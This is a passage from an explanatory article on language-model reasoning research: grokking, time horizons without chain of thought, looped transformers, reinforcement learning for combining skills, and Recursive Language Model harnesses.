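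They say their conclusions extend to large models, but they didn't test any. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) is too small to reason at all. He adds that these puzzles involve following a fixed procedure, whereas reasoning means choosing between approaches and backing out of wrong ones. His further point that people reason badly outside their own field is true, but it doesn't help decide whether models match patterns.

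A stronger objection is that the training data gave little evidence for the rule, which is also true of SCAN's "jump" test. Once the "shift twice" puzzles are removed, every puzzle that starts with a shift continues with a rotation. With only two operations and three pairs, the model could not tell that this regularity was accidental. Redhardt and colleagues' networks did generalise to new combinations after training on a wide variety of others. The puzzle experiment shows that writing out steps doesn't by itself produce a general rule, but it doesn't show what a model learns from the whole web.

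### Combining facts without writing

A model can also combine steps inside the network, without writing out the intermediate result. To say when Barack's wife was born, it has to combine two facts, that his wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. It can write "Michelle" first and use the name to find the year, but if it has to answer immediately, it must find both facts in a single forward pass.

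The *compositionality gap* is how often a model fails to combine facts that it knows separately. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work found a considerable gap in many language models, and that larger models did no better.

To find out why, they trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each. The training data contained all 40,000 facts individually, plus many conclusions that each followed from two facts. They left 5% of the facts out of these conclusions, so the model learned those facts without any examples that combined them with other facts.

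After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned the training data almost perfectly, but it got at most 9% of new conclusions right. Wang and colleagues kept training it for about 50 times as long, and its accuracy on new conclusions rose to nearly 100%, a delayed success that researchers call *grokking*. But its accuracy on conclusions from the set-aside facts was still zero after two million steps.

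The delay probably comes from competition between two solutions. At first the model memorises each conclusion separately. With 7.2 training conclusions for every fact, it has to store 8.2 items per fact, including the fact itself. A network that looks up one fact and then the other needs at most two copies of each fact. Training slightly favours simpler networks, so this second solution gradually replaces the first. As this explanation predicts, the change happened sooner with a higher ratio of conclusions to facts, but not with more data at the same ratio.

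Wang and colleagues then traced how the trained network found its answers. The lower layers looked up the first fact and produced the linking entity, such as Michelle. The upper layers looked up the second fact, so they needed their own copy of it. During training, the upper layers stored a fact only if it had served as the second fact in some conclusion. The set-aside facts had never been used this way, so the upper layers didn't contain them.

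The same kind of model had no such trouble with comparisons. When the task was to say which of two entities was younger, the lower layers looked up both ages at the same time, and the upper layers only had to compare them. The model could do this even with facts that had never been part of a comparison in training.

Neither hypothesis fully explains these results. The network had learned the rule for joining two facts and could apply it to combinations it had never seen, but only when the facts were stored in the right layers. Where they were stored depended on which combinations the training data contained.

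### How long a task models can do without writing

Researchers have since measured how well larger models reason without writing out their steps, using the time people need for the same problems. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, with no chain of thought, could solve half of the maths problems that take a person 3.5 minutes. The length of problem that models could solve half the time, measured in human minutes, had been doubling every nine months.

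A broader study by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and its partners tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks, from mathematics and programming to crosswords (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The researchers used prompts and output restrictions to stop the models from reasoning in writing. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against the time a person needs for a task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. The horizon of frontier models had doubled about once a year since 2019, roughly half as fast as on programming tasks with written reasoning.

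The human times are a weak point because, although some were measured, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated them for many benchmarks. As a check, the team also measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens o3-mini needed to solve each problem. On that scale GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens, and the growth rate was similar. Some questions test recall more than reasoning, which could inflate the results. But current models seldom have to answer without reasoning first, so the study may understate what they can do.

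The half-hour horizon for GPT-6 Astra comes from a follow-up that used 37 of these benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, so the usual curve no longer fitted well and gave a horizon of several hours. To correct for the lack of hard tasks, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. The estimate then fell to 19 to 25 minutes, depending on which benchmarks they included, and their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes.

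Critics of the estimate replied that nobody knows whether Astra would fail such tasks. Astra's results also vary widely between tasks, which a single number doesn't show. Without writing, Astra solved 77% of a set of competition maths problems, up from 39% for GPT-5.5. But it solved 31% of sudokus, up from 25%, and its horizon on KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle, was under a minute. Its horizon for 80% success across all the benchmarks was only a minute or two.

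Counting facts gives a clearer picture of the chain length. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, invented questions that are unlikely to be in any training data and asked for a one-word answer. One question starts from Belgrade. The model has to recall which inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Other versions describe Belgrade indirectly, which adds steps:

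| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the river described as the longest one through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the fall from 62% to 20% probably reflects the length of the chain rather than a gap in Astra's knowledge. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some facts are obscure, and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, with 20 to 50 attempts per question. A person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes, so a half-hour horizon doesn't mean that Astra can silently do everything a person can do in half an hour.

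### Why layers limit silent steps

Each layer of a transformer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the number of layers limits how many sequential operations a single forward pass can perform. Generating a token gets around this limit because the token goes back in at the first layer, and every layer can then work on it.

Extra tokens help a little even if they carry no information. Astra's score on the competition maths problems rose by about 12 percentage points when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 500. The added tokens let the network do more computation in parallel, though they didn't add any layers.

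A *depth-recurrent* or *looped* transformer relaxes the limit by running the same layers several times before it produces a token. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* describes a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that sends its input through 22 layers twice, so it has the depth of 44 layers but stores the weights of 22. Looping also addresses the problem that Wang and colleagues found, because a fact stored in the lower layers becomes available again on the next pass. In their experiments, sharing weights between layers improved accuracy on the set-aside facts.

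*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a looped transformer can decide whether two points in a network are connected, for inputs of any length, if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the length. Doubling the input length then adds only a fixed number of loops. One intuitive explanation is that each loop can join two known paths into one twice as long.

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, tried a similar task with a small looped network. Its design let information cross only one link per loop, so a path of eight links needed at least eight loops. After training on paths of up to five links, the network solved eight-link paths perfectly if it had enough loops, but performed at chance with one loop too few. It failed on ten-link paths. A conventional transformer with more parameters solved 77% of six-link paths and did no better than chance on eight-link paths.

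The advantage was smaller on other tasks. After training on nested true-or-false expressions up to depth 8, the looped network was still over 90% accurate at depth 14, but a conventional transformer with 6.4 times as many parameters did slightly better on the deeper expressions. On family relationships described in shuffled sentences, accuracy was close to chance when the relationship spanned nine links. Looping lets a network run more steps, but the network still has to learn how to use them.

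According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses recurrent depth, though OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its extent. OpenAI hasn't officially confirmed the design, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of computation in its current leading models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet in a test reported in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, Astra's 50% horizon without written reasoning was about seven times GPT-4's.

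Depth alone therefore doesn't explain Astra's improvement. Subramani suspects that loops help more than you would expect from their number, because they let the network retrieve facts from its early layers repeatedly. Raschka thinks that better training and data account for most of Astra's abilities. No published experiment on Astra separates these explanations.

### Most models do some of both

Researchers still disagree about how far the leading models reason. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls what they do "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says of a recent mathematical proof that "the model is reasoning like a human would". The researchers interviewed for the article accept that failures in smaller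 open models may not occur in the best ones.

Correct answers to new questions can't show that a model has learned the rule, because substitution can also produce them. The web contains many texts in which "Einstein's birthplace" and "Ulm" are interchangeable, so even Subramani's invented questions may lie within the coverage of Astra's training data. Nobody can work out that coverage for a model trained on the web. In small networks, where researchers can check, whether the network learns the rule depends on the task and the training. Wang and colleagues' transformer, trained on the same data throughout, first memorised its conclusions and later learned to derive them.

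Whether a network learns the rule can also depend on what training rewards. Chen's looped network learned to follow paths when training scored only its final answer, and a wider version trained this way solved 84% of ten-link paths. When a tenth of the score came from the answers it would have given after each loop, accuracy on those paths fell to chance. The network had learned to guess early, probably from clues such as the total number of links. After a single loop, it answered 69% of questions about 12-link paths correctly, although no information could yet have travelled from one end of the path to the other.

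## Training models to combine skills

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually raises a model's scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about why. Some think RL only makes a model more likely to do what it could already do occasionally. Others think RL can teach a model to combine its skills in ways it previously couldn't.

### What many attempts reveal

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will almost certainly fail it on a test that allows one attempt, but it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning (RL) then raises its success rate to 50%, its test score improves greatly, even though the original model could already solve the problem. Pass@k, which measures whether a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, can detect this when k is large. If RL has taught the model something new,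 the trained model should solve problems that the original can't solve even with many attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They compared open models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained further with RL. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

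Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose the original model solves problem A half the time and problem B 1% of the time. RL raises its success on A to 95% but eliminates the unusual approach that sometimes solved B. The average score on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 47.5%. With 500 attempts at each problem, however, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

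Lucky guesses could also inflate pass@k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems, which the models solved less than 5% of the time. The original model solved 25 of these, 24 of them with at least one correct chain of thought. In programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test, the original models also caught up with the RL-trained models when given enough attempts. They concluded that a model's reasoning ability after RL comes from the original model and is limited by it.

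This conclusion depends on the choice of problems. If the original model can solve nearly every problem in a benchmark given enough attempts, a new ability would hardly show in pass@k.

### Practice with pairs of functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a task that couldn't have appeared in a model's pretraining data. They wrote 25 small functions that change a string of letters and gave them uninformative names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, and func_15 puts a pair of marks around each letter. To work out func_15(func_16("aab")), a model has to get "ab" first and then «a»«b».

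Yuan and colleagues first taught the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. They showed it the function's definition, collected its correct worked answers, and fine-tuned it on those answers with the definition removed. They then trained it with RL on problems that combined two functions, rewarding it only when the final string was correct. The test problems used functions that did not appear in these combined problems.

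After RL on pairs of functions, the model solved 64% of new pairs, 27% of problems with three functions (up from about 5%), and about 15% of those with four (up from 1%). After RL on single functions, accuracy reached about 90% on single functions but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer combinations.

Imitation worked much less well than RL on the same pairs. When the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, it solved only 15% of new pairs and never more than 2.6% of problems with three functions. One likely reason is that imitation uses only successes, while RL also makes the steps in failed attempts less likely. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar contrast for a transformer whose pretraining data was fully known. Training the model to imitate its own successes helped at first, but the gains levelled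 off. With RL, it solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

Before RL on pairs, more than half of the model's wrong answers to three-function problems ignored the combination, for instance by working out just one function. Afterwards none did, and most of its mistakes were errors in carrying out a single function. Accuracy still fell more with depth than a constant error rate per function would predict. If 64% accuracy on pairs means 80% accuracy per function, the model should have solved 51% of three-function problems, nearly twice the share it did solve.

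Practice at combining string functions also helped with a different task, Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the string functions and the basics of Countdown, then used RL only on combining the string functions. The model's accuracy on three-number Countdown problems was 35%, compared with 17% without the RL and about 20% after RL on single string functions. On four-number problems, its accuracy was only about 6%. A model that had practised combining string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

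When Yuan and colleagues plotted pass@k, the original model caught up with the trained one on easy problems, with one or two functions, as the number of attempts grew. This matched what Yue and colleagues had found. On hard problems the trained model's lead widened instead, and with five functions it went from four percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

These results don't have to conflict, because the same improvement can look like a slightly better use of old abilities on a short task and like a new ability on a long one. Suppose RL raises a model's accuracy on each step from 50% to 95%. On a one-step problem, both versions will almost certainly succeed within ten attempts, so RL seems to have added nothing. On a 20-step problem, the trained model succeeds 36% of the time and the original about once in a million attempts.

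Yuan and colleagues' model could already combine two functions occasionally before RL, since its pass@k on pairs was high, although they call combining functions a new skill. The first stage of training, which contained only single functions, may also have made the model worse at recognising combinations. RL clearly turned an occasional behaviour into a regular one, which then carried over to deeper combinations that the model had almost never managed.

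Some of the deeper problems may also be easier than they look, because a three-function problem in which one function does nothing is really a two-function problem. Such problems could inflate accuracy at every depth, but they wouldn't explain why RL on pairs did so much better than the alternatives. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which reuses the task, dropped functions that duplicated others or left most of its strings unchanged, and kept only chains in which every function affected the answer.

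### RL needs occasional successes

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues'. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic problems with relabelled numbers, then used RL on chains of three to five problems in which one answer fed into the next. When the fine-tuning data included chains of two, RL greatly improved accuracy on the longer chains. Without them, RL produced no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

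The likely explanation is that RL can reinforce only what a model already does at least occasionally. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, express this in a formula. Let p be how often the model takes some useful step, such as passing the first result on to the second problem. Let Δ be the difference in success rate between attempts that include the step and attempts that don't. The strength with which RL reinforces the step is proportional to

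p × (1 − p) × Δ.

If the model takes the step in 10% of attempts and Δ is 0.8, the signal is 0.072. If it takes the step in 0.1% of attempts, the signal is 90 times weaker, and if it never takes the step, there is no signal. Yuan and colleagues started RL on pairs, which their model sometimes solved. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three, which a model with no practice at chaining would probably almost never complete.

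Their main experiment shows the same dependence for whole methods. Some of the arithmetic problems gave a starting number and a list of operations, and asked for the result. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. A model could work forwards through the operations, which suits the first kind, or backwards from the result, which suits the second. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of the model on problems with two to five operations, one for each method and one for both. They then tested them on problems with six to nine:

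| Methods in the fine-tuning data | Before RL | After RL on 2–5 operations | After RL on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The version that could use both methods used them at random before RL, and it quickly learned during RL which one to use. The version that could only work forwards never learned the other method. Its accuracy on problems whose answer was the starting number was 10.7% before RL on the longer problems and 11.0% afterwards.

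The difficulty of the RL problems also mattered. On the problems that suited it, the backwards-only version rose from 39% to 96% after RL on problems with six to nine operations, but fell to 26% after RL on problems with two to five. More practice at lengths the model had already learned didn't prepare it for longer problems.

### Practising the parts or the whole

Developers would find it convenient to train a model on small skills and rely on it to combine them, because short tasks are easier to create and check. Kong and colleagues tested this approach with string functions like those Yuan and colleagues used, and added rules for which earlier results each step receives. For example, a third function might receive only the second function's output, or the outputs of both earlier functions joined together.

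The main training, both SFT and RL, used only problems with three functions. On new combinations of two to eight functions, the model trained with SFT and then RL scored an average of 40.3 percentage points higher than the model trained with SFT alone. It also scored 43.7 points higher on single functions, which it had not been trained on separately. Since the RL model also received more training in total, this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from RL itself.

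A second comparison is more informative because it keeps the amount of RL equal. Kong and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned model each time and tested it on new combinations of four functions:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.8% |
| SFT, then RL on single skills | 14.8% |
| SFT, then RL on three-function problems | 42.6% |

Kong and colleagues then removed eight of the 24 functions from the RL problems, which lowered accuracy on combinations that needed them. Adding the missing functions back by themselves improved accuracy on the deeper combinations only a little, while adding problems that combined them with other functions restored most of the lost accuracy. So a model may need to practise each skill in combination, even after it has learned how to combine other skills.

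Models also generalised better when supervised fine-tuning (SFT) covered more functions. When SFT left out four functions that reinforcement learning (RL) later included, the final model solved 36% of new three-function combinations, compared with 55% when SFT included all four. The two models scored 96% and 98% on combinations from the training data, so testing only on those would have missed most of the gap. RL helped most when its combinations were entirely different from those in SFT, and least when it only repeated them.

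He et al. used RL to train two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the data-structure tasks behind their dependency graphs. One version trained on single operations, such as one insertion or deletion, and the other on whole sequences of operations. Both trained for the same number of steps on problems of length 5 to 10, and were tested on problems of length up to 30.

Training on single operations improved those operations but transferred poorly to sequences. The gains were small when a task repeated one operation, and there was little or no gain when the model had to switch between insertion and deletion. On tasks with merging branches, accuracy soon fell close to zero, although the model was almost perfect on the separate operations. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences, and improved single operations about as much as training on them directly. The result on the switching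 tasks also held for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and in a small trial where a model had to make several calls to software tools.

The transfer works in this direction partly because every sequence contains single operations. If an early mistake always ruins the result, a model that completes 90% of its sequences must get the first operation right at least 90% of the time. Each sequence also contained more operations than a single-operation problem, so training on sequences gave the model more practice in the same number of steps. But this difference in practice can't explain the failure on merging branches, because the model had already mastered the separate operations there.

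He and colleagues also tried SFT on sequences, using correct step-by-step solutions written by a program. The model did well on problems of the lengths it had practised but much worse on longer ones, where RL performed better.

Developers can make combined problems from existing ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins problems with checkable answers into harder ones for reinforcement learning. In the earlier *R-Horizon*, similar training greatly improved a model's results on long chains of problems.

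But practice at combining skills doesn't replace missing ones. When He and colleagues tested the sequence-trained model on tasks that required something new, such as building a KD-tree or turning a story about clinic appointments into a search tree, accuracy improved only modestly.

### Which combinations models learn first

Two problems can use the same number of skills and still differ in difficulty because of how the skills fit together. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition*, studied this with Countdown. Each of these solutions reaches 24 with three operations:

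- (1 + 3) × (2 + 4) is balanced, with two numbers on each side of the main operation.
- (5 + 1) × 3 + 6 is left-heavy, because the longer calculation comes first.
- 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) is right-heavy, because the longer calculation comes last.

The usual way of generating Countdown problems produces far more simple sums than right-heavy solutions like the third one above, because a sum of four numbers can arise in 120 ways and the right-heavy shape in only one. Park and colleagues corrected for this by choosing the shape first and then finding numbers to fit it, so that differences in accuracy wouldn't just reflect how often each shape appeared.

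They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with RL on problems with three and four numbers. The models learned balanced solutions first and right-heavy ones last. When the main operation was division, these were the shares of correct solutions among those that used each shape:

| Shape | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 88% | 91% |
| Left-heavy | 77% | 83% |
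| Right-heavy | 61% | 80% |

Park and colleagues suggest that right-heavy solutions are difficult because a model writes from left to right, so it has to write "8 ÷" before the calculation that makes this a good choice. The larger model had much less trouble, and when the main operation was subtraction, it did slightly better on right-heavy solutions than on left-heavy ones. The difficulty may therefore be specific to small models.

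The models also generalised to larger problems and to new forms of solution. With 32 attempts, they solved 68–75% of five-number problems and 41–45% of six-number problems. In a separate run, Park and colleagues removed from the training data every problem whose solution had the form A ÷ B + C, along with its four-number extensions. The smallest model learned to solve such problems anyway. Before RL, it could write expressions of this form, but they rarely solved the problem it was given. RL therefore seems to have taught it when to use a form it already knew.

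### When familiar methods don't fit

In *OMEGA*, Sun and colleagues tested length, compositional and transformative generalisation in mathematics. They wrote 40 problem generators with adjustable difficulty, covering areas such as algebra, geometry and logic puzzles.

They first tested four leading models of early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. Accuracy fell from near 100% on the easiest problems towards zero on the hardest. More attempts helped on moderately difficult problems but not on the hardest. On the hardest problems about distributing letters among containers, 32 attempts produced no correct answers, although a standard algorithm needs to track only 36 intermediate cases in the example they give.

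Accumulating slips explain only part of this fall. In DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts to find the rank of a matrix, a standard calculation in linear algebra, about 65% of the reasoning on the easiest problems was actual calculation. On harder problems, this share fell below 40% and guesses replaced calculation, even though the calculations it did carry out became more accurate. On the easiest problems, about 38% of models' wrong responses had reached the right answer before changing it.

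These scores date from early 2025, and models have since proved theorems that had been open for decades. The training experiments are more useful here because they compare the same model before and after RL. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems at a time, and the results differed for each kind of generalisation.

On larger problems, RL on the two easiest levels often helped with the next level up. In logic puzzles, where the model started at about 30% accuracy, it gained 61 percentage points on the levels it practised and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. More practice did not always overcome the model's limits. When the task was finding common divisors, accuracy on the fifth level was 3% after training on the first four.

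In the test of new combinations, the model was trained on two skills separately and then given problems that needed both. It often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but its score on the combined problems usually rose by only a few points. The gains were larger for two pairs of skills, at 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing either skill in these pairs with a related one reduced the gain.

Yuan and colleagues argue that such experiments fail because nothing in the training rewards combining skills. This is convincing, since RL on single functions also failed in their own experiment, and Redhardt and colleagues had found that skills must sometimes appear together in training. But OMEGA's combinations are also harder than nested functions, because the model has to work out how the skills fit together and can't just apply one to the result of the other. The model also hadn't mastered every skill,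 and scored only 22% on one kind of pattern-matching problem.

On problems that needed a new approach, accuracy mostly stayed near zero after RL. The one clear improvement, of ten points, came from simple cases where the old method still worked. On one set of matrix problems, RL practice with the usual method lowered the model's accuracy from 70% to 40%.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a companion study on programming, found the same weakness but more success with combinations. After RL, a model solved 60–70% of problems that combined practised features in new ways, but almost none that involved new dynamics.

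All these experiments used small models and fairly short training, so they can't show what the largest RL runs achieve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge in their own experiments, but they note that longer RL on difficult problems appears to produce some. A model can also learn a new method from examples. Yue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, unlike RL, let a model solve problems it had failed to solve even with many attempts.

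## Breaking an unfamiliar task into familiar pieces

In the training experiments, the model had to handle each unfamiliar problem as a whole. Alternatively, a *harness* can split the problem and give the model only pieces it can already solve. The harness is the program around a model that controls what input and tools the model gets in each call.

In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) call a computation *locally in-distribution* if every call to the model gets a familiar input, even when the task as a whole is new. They count an input as familiar if the model can reliably solve inputs of that kind, whether or not that exact input occurred in training. They also measured accuracy on the pieces, because the idea would be circular if success on the whole task were the only evidence of familiarity.

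Many agent harnesses put everything the model has read and written so far back into its prompt. After many steps, that prompt may look unlike anything in the training data, even if the next step is easy.

### How a Recursive Language Model works

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, proposed a harness that keeps a long input out of the prompt. A Recursive Language Model (RLM) works as follows:

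1. The harness stores the input in a running Python session, much like a file on a disk.
2. The model receives the question and the length of the input, and writes code to look at a small sample. This main call is the *root*.
3. The root writes code that cuts the input into slices and sends each slice, with a small question, to a fresh call of a model. These *sub-calls* see nothing else.
4. Code combines their short answers, and the root submits the result.

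In one test, a model received a list of 6,374 general-knowledge questions, about 618,000 characters long. Each question's answer fell into one of six categories, such as "human being", "entity" or "numeric value", but the list didn't show which. The model had to say whether the "human being" category was more or less common than "entity".

The root printed the first 500 characters, wrote code to extract the questions, and tried out a labelling prompt on five of them. It then wrote a loop that sent all the questions to sub-calls in 319 batches of up to 20. Python counted 1,442 "human being" labels, 568 "entity" labels and six "country" labels, although "country" wasn't a valid category. The root tested its prompt again, added those six to "location" and correctly answered "more common".

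The model had trained on lists of about 787 questions. In a very similar training run, it had written essentially the same program but used 41 sub-calls, compared with 321 here. The longer list made the loop run more times but hardly changed what the root had to do.

On these long lists, the sub-calls labelled about 84% of questions correctly, so around 1,000 of the 6,374 labels were probably wrong. That many errors would ruin a chain in which every step had to be right. But the split replaces a long chain with a short one (the root's seven turns) and many small, independent tasks, so one wrong label doesn't make the next one wrong. It would take hundreds of errors in the same direction to reverse a lead of 874, though fewer could reverse a smaller lead.

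### From short tasks to long ones

Zhang and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on short versions of six tasks. They then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. They did this with the bare model and with three harnesses: the RLM, a version with Python but no sub-calls, and Pi, a coding agent that uses shell commands and can start helper agents. These are the scores on the long versions, out of 1, after training on a mixture of all six short tasks:

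| Task | Times longer | Bare model | Python only | Pi | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find items hidden in a long text | 64 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Follow links in a graph | 2–8 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Mixed reading tasks | 8 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Label questions and compare counts | 8 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Find pairs of users by their questions | 4 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
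| Pick the best of many answers | 16 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Training raised the RLM's average from 0.22 to 0.68 but raised the bare model's only from 0.20 to 0.24. The harness therefore helped little until the model had been trained with it.

Some of these comparisons are less informative than they look. The longest texts had 2 to 4 million tokens, far more than the bare model was built to handle, so its score of 0.01 is weak evidence about whether it had learned the method. The graph task hardly needs a language model once someone has written the code, since a line or two of Python can find every link to a given point in a graph of any size. The labelling and pairs tasks are better evidence that sub-calls help, because no simple program can determine what kind of answer a question has.

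The model also transferred its plans to new subjects. In one experiment, it was trained to rank tweets by the stance they implied and tested on finding particular errors in chatbot transcripts. For both tasks, the program used a sub-call to score each document for relevance, then sorted the documents by score. The RLM transferred best in all three experiments of this kind.

Zhang and colleagues express the conditions for transfer as a bound. If scores run from 0 to 1,

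test score ≥ 1 − a − b − c.

Here a is how far the training score falls short of 1, and b is how much the root's choice of program shifts between the training and test tasks. The last term, c, is how much worse the same programs do on the test tasks. If a is 0.1 and the other two are 0.05 each, the test score is at least 0.8. The bound doesn't show that b and c will be small.

One of Pi's failures shows why c matters, because its plan transferred almost perfectly to a longer list even though the plan had never worked. On a list of 787 questions, Pi asked a helper to use a shell command to count the lines with each of two labels. The labels weren't in the file, so the helper's counts of 12 and 1 were meaningless, but Pi's answer happened to be right. On a list eight times longer, Pi followed the same plan, got the same two counts and gave the same answer, which was now wrong.

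### Why it helps to hide the rest of the text

A harness like this gives the model Python, extra calls and shorter inputs all at once. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of shorter inputs. They trained small transformers from scratch to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. For add(square(double(2)), 1), doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is kept as 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

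Two models with the same design were trained on the same worked solutions. One saw the full solution so far, as in an ordinary chain of thought, while the other saw only the subproblem it was working on. Both were nearly perfect on expressions within the training length. On expressions that needed solutions 1.5 to 2 times longer than the training limit, the model that saw only its current subproblem solved 99.6%, while the other solved 14.2%.

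Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to shortcuts. If an intermediate value often equals the final answer in the training examples, a model that can see that value may learn to copy it instead of doing the calculation. Copying works until the surrounding text changes. A model that can't see the value has to learn the calculation. Yang and colleagues prove that if such a model handles a subproblem correctly in training, it will also do so inside any larger problem.

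The guarantee doesn't cover new subproblems. Accuracy with the restricted view fell to 76.4% on solutions more than five times as long as the training limit, because some of the subproblems were longer than any in training.

### Training on invented tasks

Practice on the six short tasks helped much less on eight harder benchmarks, which included financial filings, legal case files and web research. The practice raised the RLM's average from 46.1% to only 48.5% for Qwen3.8-27B, a stronger open model.

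Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the root on tasks designed for each benchmark. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 separate examples from the benchmark and some of the model's earlier attempts. Opus 5.5 worked out a program that could solve such problems, then built an artificial set of tasks that the same program would solve. For web research, for instance, it created an encyclopedia of fictional people, towns and musical works. In three of the eight sets, ordinary code replaced the sub-calls, so practice took less computation.

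After fine-tuning on about 9,500 worked examples, most of them from the root, RLM-27B averaged 58.5%. That is 12.4 percentage points, or 26.9%, above the untrained model in the same harness, and it used about half as many tokens. The bare model averaged 30.5%. The gain was 31 points on a benchmark of long filings, code and game logs, but almost zero on web research.

RLM-27B still struggled with several tasks in a row. It was tested on chains of four problems, in which each correct answer unlocked the next. It solved such problems 97.5% of the time individually, so it would complete about 90% of the chains if the accuracies multiplied, but in one continuous session it completed 55.2%. After more fine-tuning taught it to solve one problem and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the whole harness, it completed 77.5%. With only a hint to do this, and no extra fine-tuning, it completed 47.2%, which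 was worse than with no hint.

### The LongCoT rerun and the "mismanaged geniuses"

In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab applied the harness to LongCoT-mini, an easier 500-problem version of the LongCoT benchmark. They used GPT-5.2 without training it further.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 in the RLM harness |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% |
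| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% |
| All | 38.7% | 50.6% |

In the failed attempts in mathematics and computer science, the model had often written code that tried every possibility until the session crashed. It also rarely checked its sub-calls' answers. The researchers asked the coding agent Claude Code to read the attempts and write tips, which described how the problems were built, worked through an invented one and warned against brute force. With the tips, the overall score rose to 65.6%. Similar tips didn't help GPT-5.2 when it ran without the harness.

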